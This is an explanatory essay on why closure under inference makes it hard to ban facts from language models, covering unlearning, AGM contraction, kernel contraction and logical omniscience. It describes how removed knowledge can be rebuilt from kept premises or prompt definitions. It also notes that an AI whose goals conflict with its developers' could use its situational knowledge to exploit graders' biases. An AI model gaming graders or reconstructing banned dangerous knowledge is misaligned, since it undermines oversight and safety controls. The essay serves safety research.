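# Closure under inference as an obstacle to banning specific facts from an AI

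## What does it mean to ban a fact from an AI?

A set of beliefs is closed under inference if it contains everything that follows from its members. Closure, an idea from logic, makes it hard to keep one particular fact from an AI system that should otherwise know a great deal. The forbidden fact is what the system must not know or believe, and its premises are the permitted facts and rules from which someone could work it out. If the system holds these premises and infers the forbidden fact from them, deleting that fact alone achieves nothing. Most research on the problem concerns large language models, which learn to produce text from an enormous body of writing and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

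A developer might want such a ban to limit what people can do with the system. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the text used to train models at the AI company Anthropic, because it could help people with basic technical backgrounds build such weapons. A ban can also limit what the system can use in its own planning. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point to a system's knowledge of its own situation, such as who made it and how its developers train it. A system whose goals conflict with its developers' could use that knowledge to exploit the known biases of the people who grade its answers. The essay *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs* addresses both concerns with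 one rule, that language models should know only what they need to. Researchers' original motive was privacy law, specifically the European "right to be forgotten", and copyright has since become another.

### Consequence and closure

To infer is to draw a conclusion from statements that support it. If the truth of those statements guarantees the truth of the conclusion, the inference is deductive and the conclusion is a consequence of the statements. A reasoner makes an inference at a particular time, and doing so takes effort, whereas consequence is a relation between statements that holds whether or not anyone has noticed it.

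Logicians write Cn(A) for the set of everything that follows from a set of statements A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives three conditions that Cn must meet. Inclusion, A ⊆ Cn(A), means that every statement in A is one of A's consequences. Monotony means that if A is part of a larger set B, then Cn(A) is part of Cn(B), so adding statements never cancels a consequence. Iteration, Cn(A) = Cn(Cn(A)), means that drawing consequences from the consequences adds nothing new. A set K is closed when it contains everything that follows from it, or K = Cn(K). No actual person or machine has a closed set of beliefs, and the philosopher Isaac Levi reads such a set as describing what someone's beliefs commit them to, which is usually more than they have thought of.

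By monotony, a fact that follows from two premises still follows from those premises plus a million others, so adding harmless knowledge does not stop the derivation. Adding the denial of the forbidden fact does not stop it either, because the set becomes inconsistent, and in classical logic everything follows from an inconsistent set, including the forbidden fact.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, supply a small example with a made-up family. Two facts and a rule are enough:

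- h: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- f: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- r: If X's husband is Z, and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y.

If X is Camila, Z is Xavier and Y is Wyatt, both conditions of the rule hold, and the result is c, that Wyatt is Camila's child.

The rule is a stipulation. In a real family, Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, and h and f alone would not settle who his mother is. So c follows from the two facts together with the rule, and the rule belongs among the premises. Wu and colleagues therefore define the deductive closure of a collection of facts relative to a set of rules, as the smallest set that contains those facts and to which the rules add nothing.

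Suppose c is the forbidden fact. A database holds h, f and c, and an engineer deletes c. The reasoner that consults the database still applies r, so it derives c again from h and f by the same substitution as before. Deleting c therefore leaves the set of consequences unchanged: Cn({h, f, r, c}) = Cn({h, f, r}). Wu and colleagues use the term superficial unlearning for removing a target fact but leaving a set of facts that implies it. Keeping c out permanently requires giving up at least one of h, f and r as well, which is why logicians study contraction, the removal of a belief together with whatever else must go.

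The person questioning the AI can also do the reasoning. Wu and colleagues consider an adversary who gets h and f from a language model by asking for them, then infers the secret without its help. This adversary would learn the secret even from a model too weak to put the two facts together.

### How a language model holds a fact

Unlike a database, a language model has no separate entry for each fact. It is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of connected processing units, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Whenever the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network does a little better. Whatever a model has learned about Xavier comes from a vast number of these adjustments, and no single weight corresponds to him. *Machine Unlearning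 Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) concludes that nobody can cleanly find and delete one piece of information in a model's weights the way one can delete a row from a table.

A model can also get facts after training, from its prompt (the text that a user or developer gives it) and, in many systems, from documents it looks up. It can use a fact from its prompt just as it uses one from its weights. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts everything in the weights, the prompt and the documents a model can retrieve as the model's knowledge. A model whose weights hold only f can produce c as soon as a user mentions Camila's marriage.

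The paper illustrates this with a toy zoology. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer bans the concept of a tiger and removes it perfectly from the model's weights. "Big" and "striped" have to stay, because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt, perhaps under another name, and the model can reason about tigers again. This thought experiment doesn't show how often real models can do the same with harder material, but it does show that removing a concept perfectly from the weights doesn't guarantee that the model can't use it.

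### Four things a ban can demand

When someone says that an AI must not know a fact, they may mean that it must not store the fact, must not believe it, must not be able to derive it, or must not state it. A system can meet one of these demands and fail the others.

The storage demand fits a database best. For a language model, it means roughly that training left no trace of the fact in the weights. Developers can pursue this by keeping the relevant text out of training, but that guarantees little about what the model will output. Bogen and colleagues note that a model that never saw a given phone number has still learned how phone numbers look, and may produce that one. In their more worrying case, the developer retrains the model without a person's health records, and a user then types in the person's address and demographic details. The model combines these with what it learned from similar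 people and reveals something true about the person's condition. The disclosure is still harmful, but closure in the logician's sense does not cover it, because it is not quite a deduction: the records of similar people guarantee nothing about this person.

Storing a claim is different from believing it. A reader can remember that the butler did it in a novel without believing that the butler existed. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs, but the word is useful if it helps predict what a model will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They took uncertain yes-or-no questions, such as whether a player in a game of Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and asked each model about every case in 16 ways, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. They then checked whether a single hidden number per case, read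 as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Talk of belief therefore seems justified for strong models, at least on questions of this kind.

Belief can be shallow, though. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) planted false facts in a model, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F (the real figure is 350). It tested whether the model used the claim in tasks several steps removed, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, whether the model kept the claim when challenged, and whether the network represented it internally as it represents true statements. When the claim came only from instructions in the prompt, the model used it in related tasks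 but gave it up under pressure. Further training on many invented documents that took the claim for granted worked better, often passing all three tests, except when the claim contradicted basic science. One model trained to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law to physics problems, then correctly marked it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. A ban in this sense may therefore hold in some conversations and fail in others.

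Closure matters when the demand is that the system be unable to derive the forbidden fact. If A is everything the system has to work with, the fact must lie outside Cn(A). This is stricter than demanding that the fact not be stored. By Inclusion, everything in A is also in Cn(A), so a fact that cannot be derived is not stored either, but Camila's family shows that a fact can be derivable without being stored. Barez and colleagues expect the same of dangerous knowledge, and warn that a model that has lost a particular route for making a chemical may rebuild the capability from the harmless chemistry it kept. Read literally, the demand is also stricter than most developers need, because Cn(A) contains consequences so remote that no existing system would reach them.

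The last demand concerns only the system's output. Developers can train a model to refuse certain questions, or put a filter between the model and the user. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, class such measures as suppression rather than removal, since the capability remains available to anyone who gets round the block. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter has to recognise Spiderman to block pictures of him, so the system as a whole must contain the information that the developer wanted out of the model.

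The reason for the ban determines whether the AI must only avoid stating the fact or must also be unable to use it. If the aim is to prevent people from misusing the fact, silence may be enough, provided that determined users cannot get the AI to reveal it and that the AI also withholds premises from which they could infer it. Silence does not help if the concern is that the AI itself might plan with the fact, because it can do so without ever stating it.

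### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a comparatively small amount of text. The forget set is the part of the training data whose influence they want to remove. The retain set is the rest, or in practice a small sample of it, whose influence they want to keep.

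*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) states the ideal compactly. Let D be the training data, D_f the forget set and D_r what is left when one takes D_f out of D. Exact unlearning yields the model that the same training procedure would have produced from D_r alone. The sure way to get that model is to train again from the beginning, which for a large model is often prohibitively expensive. Developers mostly settle for an approximation. They fine-tune the existing model to make the following sum as small as possible:

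(forget loss on D_f) + λ × (ordinary loss on D_r)

A loss is a number that measures how poorly the model does what the developer wants. The first term falls as the model stops reproducing the forget set, the second stays low as long as the model retains everything else, and λ sets the weight of the second. Some methods called unlearning leave the weights unchanged and alter the prompt or the way the model selects words. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that these methods do not truly remove the information, which puts them in the same category as filters.

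Deciding which facts belong in each set is harder than it looks from the formula. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) observes that a test of forgetting has to ask for the same fact in many wordings, while the facts to be kept include every fact separate from the target, a far larger set that nobody writes down in full. How much the model must forget depends on where this second set begins.

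A ban applies to a proposition, but the definitions cover only data. Suppose a developer puts every sentence that names Wyatt as Camila's child into the forget set. The records of Camila's marriage and Wyatt's paternity stay in the retain set, since neither mentions the forbidden fact. The developer then trains a new model from scratch on the retain set. This is exact unlearning, but a model that has learned both records and applies the rule will still answer that Camila's child is Wyatt. To get a different answer, the developer would have to move one of the records into the forget set as well.

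## Why must a premise go when a deducible fact is removed?

Camila's family is one case of a general result. Let p be the forbidden fact and B the set of beliefs that the system retains. A kernel of p is a set of beliefs that implies p but would no longer do so if any one member were removed. In the family example, {h, f, r} is a kernel of c. Suppose B contains a kernel X of p.

1. X implies p, so p is in Cn(X).
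2. X is part of B, so by Monotony Cn(X) is part of Cn(B), and p is in Cn(B).
3. If B is closed, then Cn(B) = B, so p is in B.

A closed set without p must therefore lack at least one member of every kernel of p. Removing one member of each kernel from B is also enough to stop it from implying p. Garapa and Reis (2022), in *Generalized Partial Meet and Kernel Contractions*, make the usual assumption of compactness, which means that whatever follows from a set follows from finitely many of its members. If the remaining set still implied p, some finite part of it would too, and discarding that part's unneeded members would leave a kernel. But the remaining set contains no kernel, so it doesn't imply p.

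Only the last step of the argument depends on closure. A system that misses some consequences of its beliefs can hold all of X without holding p, although p is still in Cn(B).

Logical truths are the one exception because they can be deduced without premises. Their only kernel is the empty set, which has no member to remove, so no contraction can rid a closed set of "Wyatt is Camila's child or he isn't". A theorem of geometry can be removed, but only by removing one of the axioms it depends on.

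### The theory of contraction

Logicians call the standard theory of such removals AGM, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where the same difficulty arises because repealing a provision achieves little if the remaining ones imply it.

Let K be a closed set of beliefs, and K÷p what is left of it after contraction by p. Contraction should remove p and as little else as possible. The natural candidates for K÷p are the remainders, which are the subsets of K that do not imply p but would imply it if any missing member of K were added back. In a simpler example with a small set that isn't closed, {h, f, r, c}, and the forbidden fact c, the remainders are {h, f}, {h, r} and {f, r}.

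A reasoner could adopt one remainder, but that requires a preference the reasoner may not have. Suppose someone wants to keep the rule r and has no reason to trust the marriage record more than the paternity record. Then {h, r} and {f, r} are equally good, and the cautious course is to keep only what they share, which is r. AGM's method, partial meet contraction, uses a selection function to pick the best remainders and defines K÷p as their intersection.

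The extreme versions of this method give bad results on closed sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains contraction by treating a belief set as the set of possible worlds where all the beliefs are true. Giving up p then means admitting some worlds where p is false. Intersecting all the remainders admits every such world, including those where Lyon is the capital of France, so a reasoner who gave up "Wyatt is Camila's child" this way would also lose the belief that Paris is the capital. Adopting a single remainder admits exactly one such world. If the reasoner later learned that Wyatt was not Camila's child, only that world would be left, and the reasoner would have a firm opinion on every question, including the number of hairs on Wyatt's head.

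One can also describe contraction by the conditions it should meet. AGM has six basic postulates:

- Closure: K÷p = Cn(K÷p). The result is closed.
- Success: p is not in Cn(K÷p), unless p is a logical truth.
- Inclusion: K÷p ⊆ K. Contraction adds no beliefs.
- Vacuity: if K does not imply p, then K÷p = K.
- Extensionality: if p and q are logically equivalent, then K÷p = K÷q.
- Recovery: K ⊆ (K÷p)+p, where "+p" means adding p and closing the result. Putting p back restores everything that left with it.

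A central theorem of the field is that an operation on a closed set satisfies all six basic AGM postulates for contraction exactly when it is a partial meet contraction.

Deleting only c from a closed set K leaves statements that still imply c, so the result violates Closure. Closing the set again brings c back, which violates Success. At least one premise used to deduce c must therefore be removed too. Extensionality makes the result the same for any equivalent wording of c.

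### Recovery

Recovery is the most debated of the postulates. It seems plausible when a person stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then believes it again, since she seems to end up where she started. It is much less plausible in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears that the book is a novel. The reader gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child, and so also the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter. Later a reliable source reports that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery then requires the reader to conclude that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, which is absurd.

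Another example has worse results. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal, and later gives up both beliefs. This person then learns that George is a shoplifter. Shoplifters are criminals, so the belief that George is a criminal returns, and by Recovery so does the belief that he is a mass murderer.

Let p be "Cleopatra had a child" and s "Cleopatra had a son". Closure causes the trouble because a closed set that contains s also contains the conditional p → s, "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". Classical logic counts a conditional as true whenever its second half is true. Every remainder keeps this conditional. Suppose that adding p → s to some remainder would bring p back. The remainder would then already imply that p is true if p → s is. But p → s is automatically true when p is false, so the remainder would rule out p being false and therefore imply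 p, which no remainder does. Once p returns, s follows from p and the conditional.

Recovery would be an awkward property in a system subject to a ban. Suppose the developer contracts by c, that Wyatt is Camila's child, and chooses to give up f, that his father is Xavier. If the contraction satisfies Recovery, the system keeps the conditional "if Wyatt is Camila's child, then his father is Xavier". If a user then tells the system that Wyatt is Camila's child, it can again deduce that his father is Xavier.

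Dropping Recovery while keeping closed sets has proved difficult. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied an alternative called severe withdrawal, which gives up more beliefs and avoids Recovery, but it makes unrelated beliefs depend on each other. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, there is at least one of these beliefs that she could not give up without losing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the search for a plausible way to contract closed sets without Recovery as still open.

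### Belief bases and kernel contraction

A belief base avoids the problem because it contains only the beliefs that someone holds independently of others, and it is usually not closed under inference. A person who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but has no separate reason to believe it. If the first belief goes, the second should too. In the Cleopatra case, the base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter". Contraction by "she had a child" removes both, and adding "she had a child" later restores neither, because the conditionals that would restore them were never in the base.

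The same change can have different effects on two bases with the same consequences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob infers the second from the first and his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Both then learn that the party will oppose it. Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects her not to. By the same reasoning, two AI systems could answer every question alike and still lose different facts when a developer removes the same fact from each.

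The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson introduced a method for bases that works directly on kernels. Dawood's *An Algorithmic Study of Kernel Contraction in EL* (2017) illustrates it with three beliefs: we are in Canada, the temperature is 30 °C, and if it is 30 °C in Canada then it is summer. Together they form a kernel of "it is summer", and if any one is removed, the other two no longer imply it. When there are several kernels, an incision function chooses which beliefs to remove. According to Garapa and Reis, it may select only beliefs that belong to some kernel, and it must select at least one from every non-empty kernel. The contracted base is the original base minus the selected beliefs.

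These conditions guarantee that p no longer follows, but they allow more to be removed than necessary. Suppose that the base is {x, y, z} and that the kernels of p are {x, z} and {y, z}. An incision function may take z from the first kernel and y from the second, which leaves {x}, although removing z alone would have been enough. Partial meet contraction cannot produce {x}, because the remainders are {x, y} and {z}, so it can leave only {x, y}, {z} or the empty set. Every partial meet contraction of a base is a kernel contraction, but this example shows that the converse is false.

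### A family with several routes to the same fact

We now add m, "Wyatt's mother is Camila", to the family records. Wu and colleagues use several rules, including r′, by which Y is X's child if X is Y's mother. The base therefore contains the forbidden fact c and two ways to deduce it. If we treat the rules as fixed, the kernels are {c}, {h, f} and {m}.

Both c and m must be removed, since each is the only member of its kernel. Removing either h or f as well is enough to prevent c from being deduced, so there are two minimal removals: {c, m, h} and {c, m, f}. The first deletes the fact of whom Camila married but keeps the fact of who Wyatt's father is, and the second does the reverse.

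The rules are premises too, so the kernels become {c}, {h, f, r} and {m, r′}, which gives 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 minimal removals. The removals that include r′ are hardly serious options. Given that Camila is a woman, r′ is true because of what "mother" and "child" mean, and a system that dropped it would no longer have the right meaning for one of those words. The rule r is easier to doubt, because stepchildren are exceptions to it.

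In larger families, there are far more ways to remove a fact. Another of Wu and colleagues' rules says that if C's mother is A, and B's sister is C, then A's child is B. Suppose the system has only this rule and must keep it, and Wyatt has n sisters. For each sister, the base records that Camila is her mother and that she is Wyatt's sister. Each pair of records is a kernel of c, and no two pairs share a record. A minimal removal therefore takes exactly one record from each pair, and either will do, so there are 2ⁿ minimal removals, or 1,024 for ten sisters. All of them satisfy Success and Inclusion and lose exactly n records, so there is no logical reason to prefer one to another.

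Wu and colleagues also found many minimal removals in the test data they built, which contain 400 family relationships among 100 fictitious people. Their algorithm, which generates minimal removals at random, returned between 6 and 17 different ones for more than half of the facts.

### Finding the smallest removal

A removal can be minimal without being the smallest possible. If the rules are again held fixed and we add the record w, "Xavier's wife is Camila", the system can infer h from w. Then {w, f} is also a kernel, and removing h without w achieves nothing, because the system can infer h again. The minimal removals are now {c, m, f} and {c, m, h, w}. Restoring any member of either set would bring c back, but {c, m, f} is smaller.

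Finding a minimal set of facts to remove is fairly straightforward. Wu and colleagues' algorithm randomly picks one fact to remove from every combination that yields the target. It then does the same for the facts it picked, since other facts may imply them. Finally, it goes through the removed facts and restores each one that doesn't make the target deducible again.

Finding the smallest removal is much harder. Given a list of kernels, the task is to find the smallest set that contains at least one member of each, which computer scientists call the minimum hitting set problem. Dawood notes that it is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would also give quick solutions to a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known. The obvious shortcut is to keep removing whichever belief appears in the most unbroken kernels, but this can remove more beliefs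 than necessary. Suppose there are six kernels. Belief u is in the first three, v is in the last three, and z is in the middle four. The shortcut removes z first and then one more belief for each of the two remaining kernels, making three removals when removing just u and v would have been enough.

Listing the kernels can also be slow. Dawood works with EL, a simple logic for hierarchies of concepts. Finding a single kernel in EL takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the base. But there can be exponentially many kernels, and listing them all then takes exponential time.

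The problem becomes easy when every kernel is a chain. For example, "every human is a mammal" and "every mammal is an animal" together imply that every human is an animal. If we draw each concept as a point and each belief as an arrow between two points, every path from "human" to "animal" is a kernel, and breaking all the kernels means cutting all the paths. The smallest set of arrows that does this is called a minimum cut. The Ford–Fulkerson algorithm finds it by calculating how much could flow through the network if the arrows were pipes. According to Dawood, the time this takes grows no faster than the square of the number of arrows.

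In one of Dawood's examples, a graph has four paths from C to D. Each runs through X or Y to Z, then to A, then through E or F to D. Cutting a random arrow on each path might remove four beliefs, but all the paths share the arrow from Z to A, so cutting that one breaks all four.

This method fails when a conclusion needs several premises side by side. In the toy zoology of the previous section, a cat that is big and striped is a tiger. Suppose the forbidden fact is that an animal called Raja is a tiger, and the base holds three separate records: Raja is a cat, Raja is big, and Raja is striped. These records and the rule form one kernel, and removing any of them breaks it. In a graph, though, the records are three arrows leaving the same point, which would normally represent alternative routes. For such cases, Dawood's algorithm adds a combined point, here "big striped cat", with an arrow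 to it from Raja. It may then cut that new arrow and leave the three original records in place, which still imply the forbidden fact.

### Which premise should go?

Logic doesn't determine which premise to remove, so the choice has to depend on how valuable each premise is. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, which is roughly how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. A law of nature explains much more than a single fact, so when the two together imply p, the fact is normally the one to give up. Dawood turns this into a practical rule, which is to prefer removing specific beliefs before general ones.

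This preference can conflict with the wish to remove as few beliefs as possible. In the family with ten sisters, giving up the sister rule would break all ten kernels, while keeping it would mean giving up ten records. Counting beliefs therefore favors removing the rule, but the count ignores that the rule also lets the system work out parents and children in every other family it knows about, while the ten records concern only this one. For chains, a developer using the minimum-cut method could account for this by giving the arrows for valuable beliefs a high capacity, so that the algorithm avoids cutting them. Experiments would be needed to measure how much a language model actually loses when developers remove premises from it.

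A reasoner can also choose which premise to give up by asking what would be true if p were false. Bonanno (2023), in *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals*, shows that AGM contraction is equivalent to this test. A belief survives contraction by p if the reasoner holds it and also believes that it would still be true if p were false. Suppose Wyatt were not Camila's child. Someone who thinks he would then be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage might keep h and f and give up r. Someone else might think he would belong to another family, and so keep h and r and give up f. Their answers differ because they have different beliefs about this family.

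Asking what would be true if a belief were false suits a reasoner who has lost the grounds for that belief. In Bonanno's example, a prosecutor believes a defendant is guilty because of a confession, then learns that the confession was extorted. The question matters little to a developer who bans a fact, since the fact is usually true and its grounds are sound. The developer has more reason to ask which premises the system's users can best do without, and which are dangerous in their own right.

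### Lowering confidence instead

Perhaps the system could keep all its premises and merely be less sure of them. Probability theory limits how far this can go. Following Adams and Levine, define the uncertainty U of a statement as the probability that it is false. If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. Therefore:

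U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + … + U(premise n)

Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, proved a version of this for premises that each have a probability of at least 1 − e. A conclusion deduced from n such premises has a probability of at least 1 − ne, and Suppes showed that this lower bound cannot be raised in general.

If the rule r is certain and the developer wants the system to give c a probability of at most 0.5, then U(c) must be at least 0.5. U(h) and U(f) must therefore add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them must be 0.25 or more. This means the system must give h or f a probability of at most 0.75.

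Lowering h and f to 0.75 each brings c down to 0.5 only if h and f are never false together and c is false whenever either of them is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) states that some assignment of probabilities reaches this limit whenever the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them. If h and f are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, and c is at least that probable. Two equally probable, independent premises would have to fall to about 0.71 before c could fall to 0.5.

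A ceiling of 0.5 is also generous. Someone who knew only that Camila's one child was among a hundred people would give Wyatt a probability of 0.01. For the system's probability to be that low, U(h) and U(f) must add up to at least 0.99, so the system must give at least one of h and f a probability of 0.505 or less. A system that uncertain about a marriage or a father has more or less lost that fact.

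The limit also applies to each kernel separately. With m back in the records and r′ certain, c is at least as probable as m, so m must fall to 0.5 or below however doubtful h and f have become. Adding a doubtful route to c doesn't raise the limit on U(c) either. If U(h) and U(f) are 0.1 each and U(m) is 0.4, h and f alone keep U(c) at or below 0.2, even though the sum over all three premises is 0.6.

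If the rule itself is uncertain, it counts as another premise, and its effect depends on how one reads it. Suppes compares two readings of "if B, then A", where B has probability p. If the rule means only that B is false or A is true, and has probability r, then A has a probability of at least r + p − 1. If r is instead the probability of A given B, then A has a probability of at least r × p. With r and p both at 0.7, the lower limits are 0.4 and 0.49. The second reading is more natural for a rule with exceptions, such as the one about stepchildren, and it leaves the developer less room to lower the probability of A.

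When a deduction needs many premises, a system can reject the conclusion while lowering its confidence in each premise only slightly. To keep the conclusion's probability at or below 0.5, at least one premise must be at 0.75 or less if there are two premises, but only at 0.95 or less if there are ten. If exactly one of 1,000 lottery tickets will win, the statement that a given ticket will lose has a probability of 0.999. Together, the thousand such statements imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. A system could likewise be nearly sure of every premise in a very long deduction and still reject the conclusion. It could not do this with a fact that follows from only two records, such as the identity of Camila's child.

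## Does a knower know everything that follows from what it knows?

If beliefs are closed under inference, a developer has to remove a premise along with the forbidden fact, but nobody's beliefs are actually closed. Someone who has learned the rules of chess has all the information needed to work out whether White can force a win, but still doesn't know the answer. A reasoner with limited time, memory or concepts is called a bounded reasoner. If an AI system is also bounded, a developer could perhaps leave h, f and r in place and rely on the system never inferring c. How safe that is depends on why reasoners miss consequences. Logicians have several explanations, most of which began as repairs to a theory in which a knower knows everything that follows from what it knows.

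### Knowledge as ruling out possibilities

That theory is epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, as Jaakko Hintikka presented it in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). It is based on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every world compatible with the agent's information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Zoe hears a hen clucking in a yard that she can't see. Every world compatible with her information contains a hen, so she knows that there is one. The yard may also contain a dog that never barks. Some worlds compatible with her information contain the dog and others don't, so she doesn't know whether it is there.

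The three statements h, f and c about Camila's family can each be true or false, which gives eight combinations, and we can treat each combination as a world. For these three people, the rule r amounts to "if h and f, then c", so it is false only in the world where h and f are true and c is false. A system that knows r has ruled that world out. Learning h rules out the four worlds where h is false, which leaves three, and learning f rules out two of those. In the one remaining world Wyatt is Camila's child, so the system knows c. It didn't have to infer c, because every world where c is false is also one where r, h or f is false, and those worlds were already ruled out.

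The same result follows from two principles of the logic. Write Kφ for "the system knows φ".

- Axiom K: if K(φ → ψ) and Kφ, then Kψ. If φ → ψ and φ are both true in every world left open, so is ψ.
- Generalization: if φ is a theorem, so is Kφ. A theorem is true in every world, and therefore in every world left open.

Suppose the system knows h, f and r.

1. Since c follows from h, f and r, the statement h → (f → (r → c)) is a theorem.
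2. By generalization, K(h → (f → (r → c))).
3. The system knows h, so axiom K gives K(f → (r → c)).
4. The system knows f, so axiom K gives K(r → c).
5. The system knows r, so axiom K gives Kc.

An argument with more premises only needs more uses of axiom K. With no premises, generalization alone makes the agent know every logical truth, however long. The agent is therefore logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) gives an example from computer security where this assumption causes trouble. An adversary may know a large number and the rules of arithmetic, which together determine the number's factors, and still be unable to find them. Standard epistemic logic describes this adversary as already knowing the factors.

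Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven conditions called logical omniscience. The strongest is that an agent who knows φ knows everything that φ entails. People often violate it because they overlook entailments that nobody has pointed out to them. A weaker condition is closure under known implication: an agent who knows φ, and also knows that if φ then ψ, knows ψ. A system that knows h, f and r but not c violates this condition too, because it already knows the rule and only has to apply it to reach c.

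### Is omniscience a reasonable idealization?

Hintikka saw from the start that a person who knows p "may fail to see that p entails q". He replied that his logic describes what people can defend. Suppose a woman says that she knows h, f and r but doesn't know whether c. Hintikka called such a position indefensible, because someone could take her through the argument, and if she would accept it, she could not reasonably go on saying that she doesn't know.

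Jago argues that this doesn't match the logic in either direction. Almost everyone accepts without argument that nothing can be red and green all over at once, but this is not a truth of logic, so the logic doesn't imply that anyone knows it. There are also valid arguments that a given person would never accept, because a sentence in them is too long for any human to take in or because the person rejects some rule of classical logic. One could instead call it indefensible to deny knowing q whenever q can be proved from what one knows, regardless of what one would accept. That fits the logic exactly, but it no longer explains why anyone should count as knowing q.

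Hintikka's original version is still useful for thinking about a ban because it describes what a user could persuade a system to accept. If the system holds the premises and accepts each small step, the user only has to lay out the steps.

Isaac Levi reads a closed set as a set of commitments, which he distinguishes from a person's performance. Someone who believes h, f and r is committed to believing c, much as someone who makes a promise is committed to keeping it even if she forgets. If she doesn't believe c, she has fallen short, and she can correct this by thinking longer or getting help. On this reading, closure describes her commitments correctly, without idealization. A developer who leaves the premises in place accepts the AI's commitment to c and relies on the AI performing poorly, even though AI developers work hard to improve performance.

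In 1991 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker asked what kind of idealization logical omniscience could be. Physicists who ignore friction get nearly the right answer when there is little of it, but people who know the axioms of arithmetic are far from knowing all its theorems. Omniscience is also not obviously a standard that people should try to meet, since hardly anyone would benefit from believing every trivial consequence of the news. Stalnaker also observed that computation would make no sense for an omniscient agent, which would have nothing left to work out.

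Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show how assuming that people know every logical truth leads to bad advice. Professor Moriarty threatens to explode a bomb unless Watson solves a logic problem within seconds, although experts need hours for it. Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it implies that Watson is already certain of the answer and should not bother with the note, though any sensible person would look at it.

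### Worlds that only look possible

To describe a system that holds h, f and r but not c, one has to give up some part of Hintikka's account. Hintikka himself did so in 1975. He listed four claims that cannot all be true:

1. A person knows φ exactly when φ is true in every world that her information leaves open.
2. People sometimes know a statement without knowing one of its logical consequences.
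3. A logical truth is a statement that is true in every possible world.
4. Every world that a person's information leaves open is logically possible.

He rejected the fourth because someone who hasn't worked out all the consequences of what she knows may have to treat a world with a hidden contradiction as possible.

In Halpern and Pucella's version, each impossible world has an arbitrary list of the statements that are true in it. Suppose the system leaves open one impossible world whose list includes h, f and r but not c. The system still knows the three premises, because they are true in every world it leaves open, but it doesn't know c, because c is not true in the impossible one. If reflection led the system to rule out that world, it would then know c.

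But arbitrary lists allow too much. A world could list "Camila's husband is Xavier and Wyatt's father is Xavier" without listing "Camila's husband is Xavier". Hintikka wanted only worlds whose contradictions are too subtle for a competent logician to notice, and he found them in Veikko Rantala's urn models. To test the general rule r, imagine drawing three people from an urn to stand for X, Z and Y. In an ordinary world the urn holds the same people at every draw, but in some urn models people go missing at later draws. If nobody goes missing before the fourth draw, the world looks normal to anyone who considers only statements that need three draws or fewer. Hintikka argued that a person who understands a statement has to consider as many draws as that statement needs, but has no logical reason to consider more.

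This version doesn't help a developer with Camila's family. Testing r takes three draws, while h, f and c name particular people and take none. So if a world behaves normally for three draws and h, f and r are true in it, c is true in it too. Hintikka's subtle worlds can make the premises true and the conclusion false only when reaching the conclusion takes more draws than understanding the premises does.

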